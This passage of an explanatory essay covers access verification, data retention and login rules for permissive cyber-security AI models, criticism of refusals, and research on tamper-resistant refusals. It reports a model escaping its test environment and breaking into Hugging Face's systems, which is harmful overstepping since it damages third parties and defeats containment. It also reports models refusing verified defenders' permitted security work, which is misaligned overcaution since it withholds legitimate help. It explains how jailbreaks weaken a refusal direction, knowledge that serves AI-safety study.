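Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their business registration. Red Team Access also requires evidence of the team's work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

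Checks at the door can't catch everyone, and a single request may reveal little about its purpose. This is the case for retaining data. If a reviewer has a 2% chance of recognising misuse from any one request, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching it somewhere in 100 requests is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Keeping a record of requests lets the company look for patterns across them, since real requests aren't independent. Anthropic therefore requires data retention by default, though an organisation that is already exempt for its most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI likewise warns that it may limit use of its permissive models without retention, especially through third-party platforms, where it may know less about who is asking and why.

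Accounts with looser safeguards are more valuable to thieves, so Anthropic and OpenAI both regulate how customers log in. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak customers to use hardware security keys since September.

None of this helps if the model itself oversteps its task. Bianco recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. An identity check could not have prevented the break-in, because no user had bad intentions. OpenAI now advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to add a separate review of risky actions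 before the software carries them out.

### What security practitioners object to

The Hugging Face incident is also critics' best example of refusals doing harm. According to Bianco, the company tried to investigate the break-in with its usual hosted model, which refused. Having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco calls such delays a "safety penalty" that affects defenders but not attackers. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready.

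*Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (TechTarget, 2026) describes security companies moving to several models at once and to open-weight models on their own machines. This shift weakens the case for strict safeguards on hosted models, because a monitored service loses honest requests when defenders leave and can no longer see what attackers do once they leave. Switching makes sense for a company that can run and secure its own model, but Bianco acknowledges that most organisations lack Hugging Face's expertise.

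Verified users can still be refused. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for approved users, and in its own test the model left 42.7% of advanced requests uncompleted. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in response. Anthropic warns approved customers that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards. Neither company reports how often it wrongly blocks verified users in ordinary work.

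People who haven't applied also have complaints. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objects to having to submit an ID, wait days for a decision and give up exemptions from data retention to get permission to protect their own service.

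Anthropic's published terms set a target of two days for a decision on Defense Access and allow some retention exemptions to continue. Anthropic also tells customers they don't need the program for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or patching known issues. But the engineer's work sounds like everyday secure development, and the safeguards blocked it anyway. Anthropic has said it is working to reduce false positives for secure coding. In June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5 and that some legitimate work might get diverted as a result.

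A deeper objection is that the companies deciding who gets access also profit from selling it. Access to the best models has become a competitive advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted model.

OpenAI replies that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the decisions over time. Clear criteria would make favouritism harder, but the company still chooses them, and that choice affects who gets access. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, an independent tester can apply only for Defense Access, however skilled they are, because the higher tiers are for organisations. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been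 registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers, among other conditions. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The hospital faces the same choice on a small scale when it decides which staff may ask about toxic doses. A rule that allows only pharmacists would be easy to check, but it would block a nurse working overnight in the emergency department. The hospital could allow more roles, or keep the strict rule and provide a fast way to request an exception.

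### Making a model resistant to edits

A developer that publishes its weights can't check users' identities, so it might try to train a model whose refusals survive tampering. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2025), Yu, Do and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to work by weakening the refusal direction inside a model. They therefore trained models to refuse harmful requests with that direction removed, so the models had to learn to refuse without relying entirely on it. This made three models more resistant to a range of attacks.

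This creates a problem for legitimate operators, because an edit to the weights has the same effect whether a hospital or a poisoner makes it. If removing a direction no longer weakens warranted refusals, removing part of it may no longer weaken false ones either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found something similar unintentionally when removing the refusal direction had little effect on a model they had fine-tuned on data that included refusals. The same kind of edit would probably have done little to reduce over-refusal in that model.

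Making refusals harder to remove may not entirely prevent useful adjustments. The preference training that Nguyen and colleagues tested spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, which should make it harder to disable by altering a few of them. Yet in a single run, a steering vector reduced that model's over-refusal with little loss of safety. The researchers did not test whether someone could remove all of its refusals. Even a model that withstands the removal of a direction may lose its refusals through fine-tuning, which can change all its weights.

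A developer could limit the conflict by making only the most serious refusals hard to change, such as those about biological weapons, and leaving the rest adjustable. This works better when the model represents the two groups separately, and the results for small models in *Refusal Steering* suggest that some models separate them poorly.

Another option is to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less of it. That might work for weapons, which few operators need to discuss, but it would not work for toxic doses, because the pharmacists need that information from the model.
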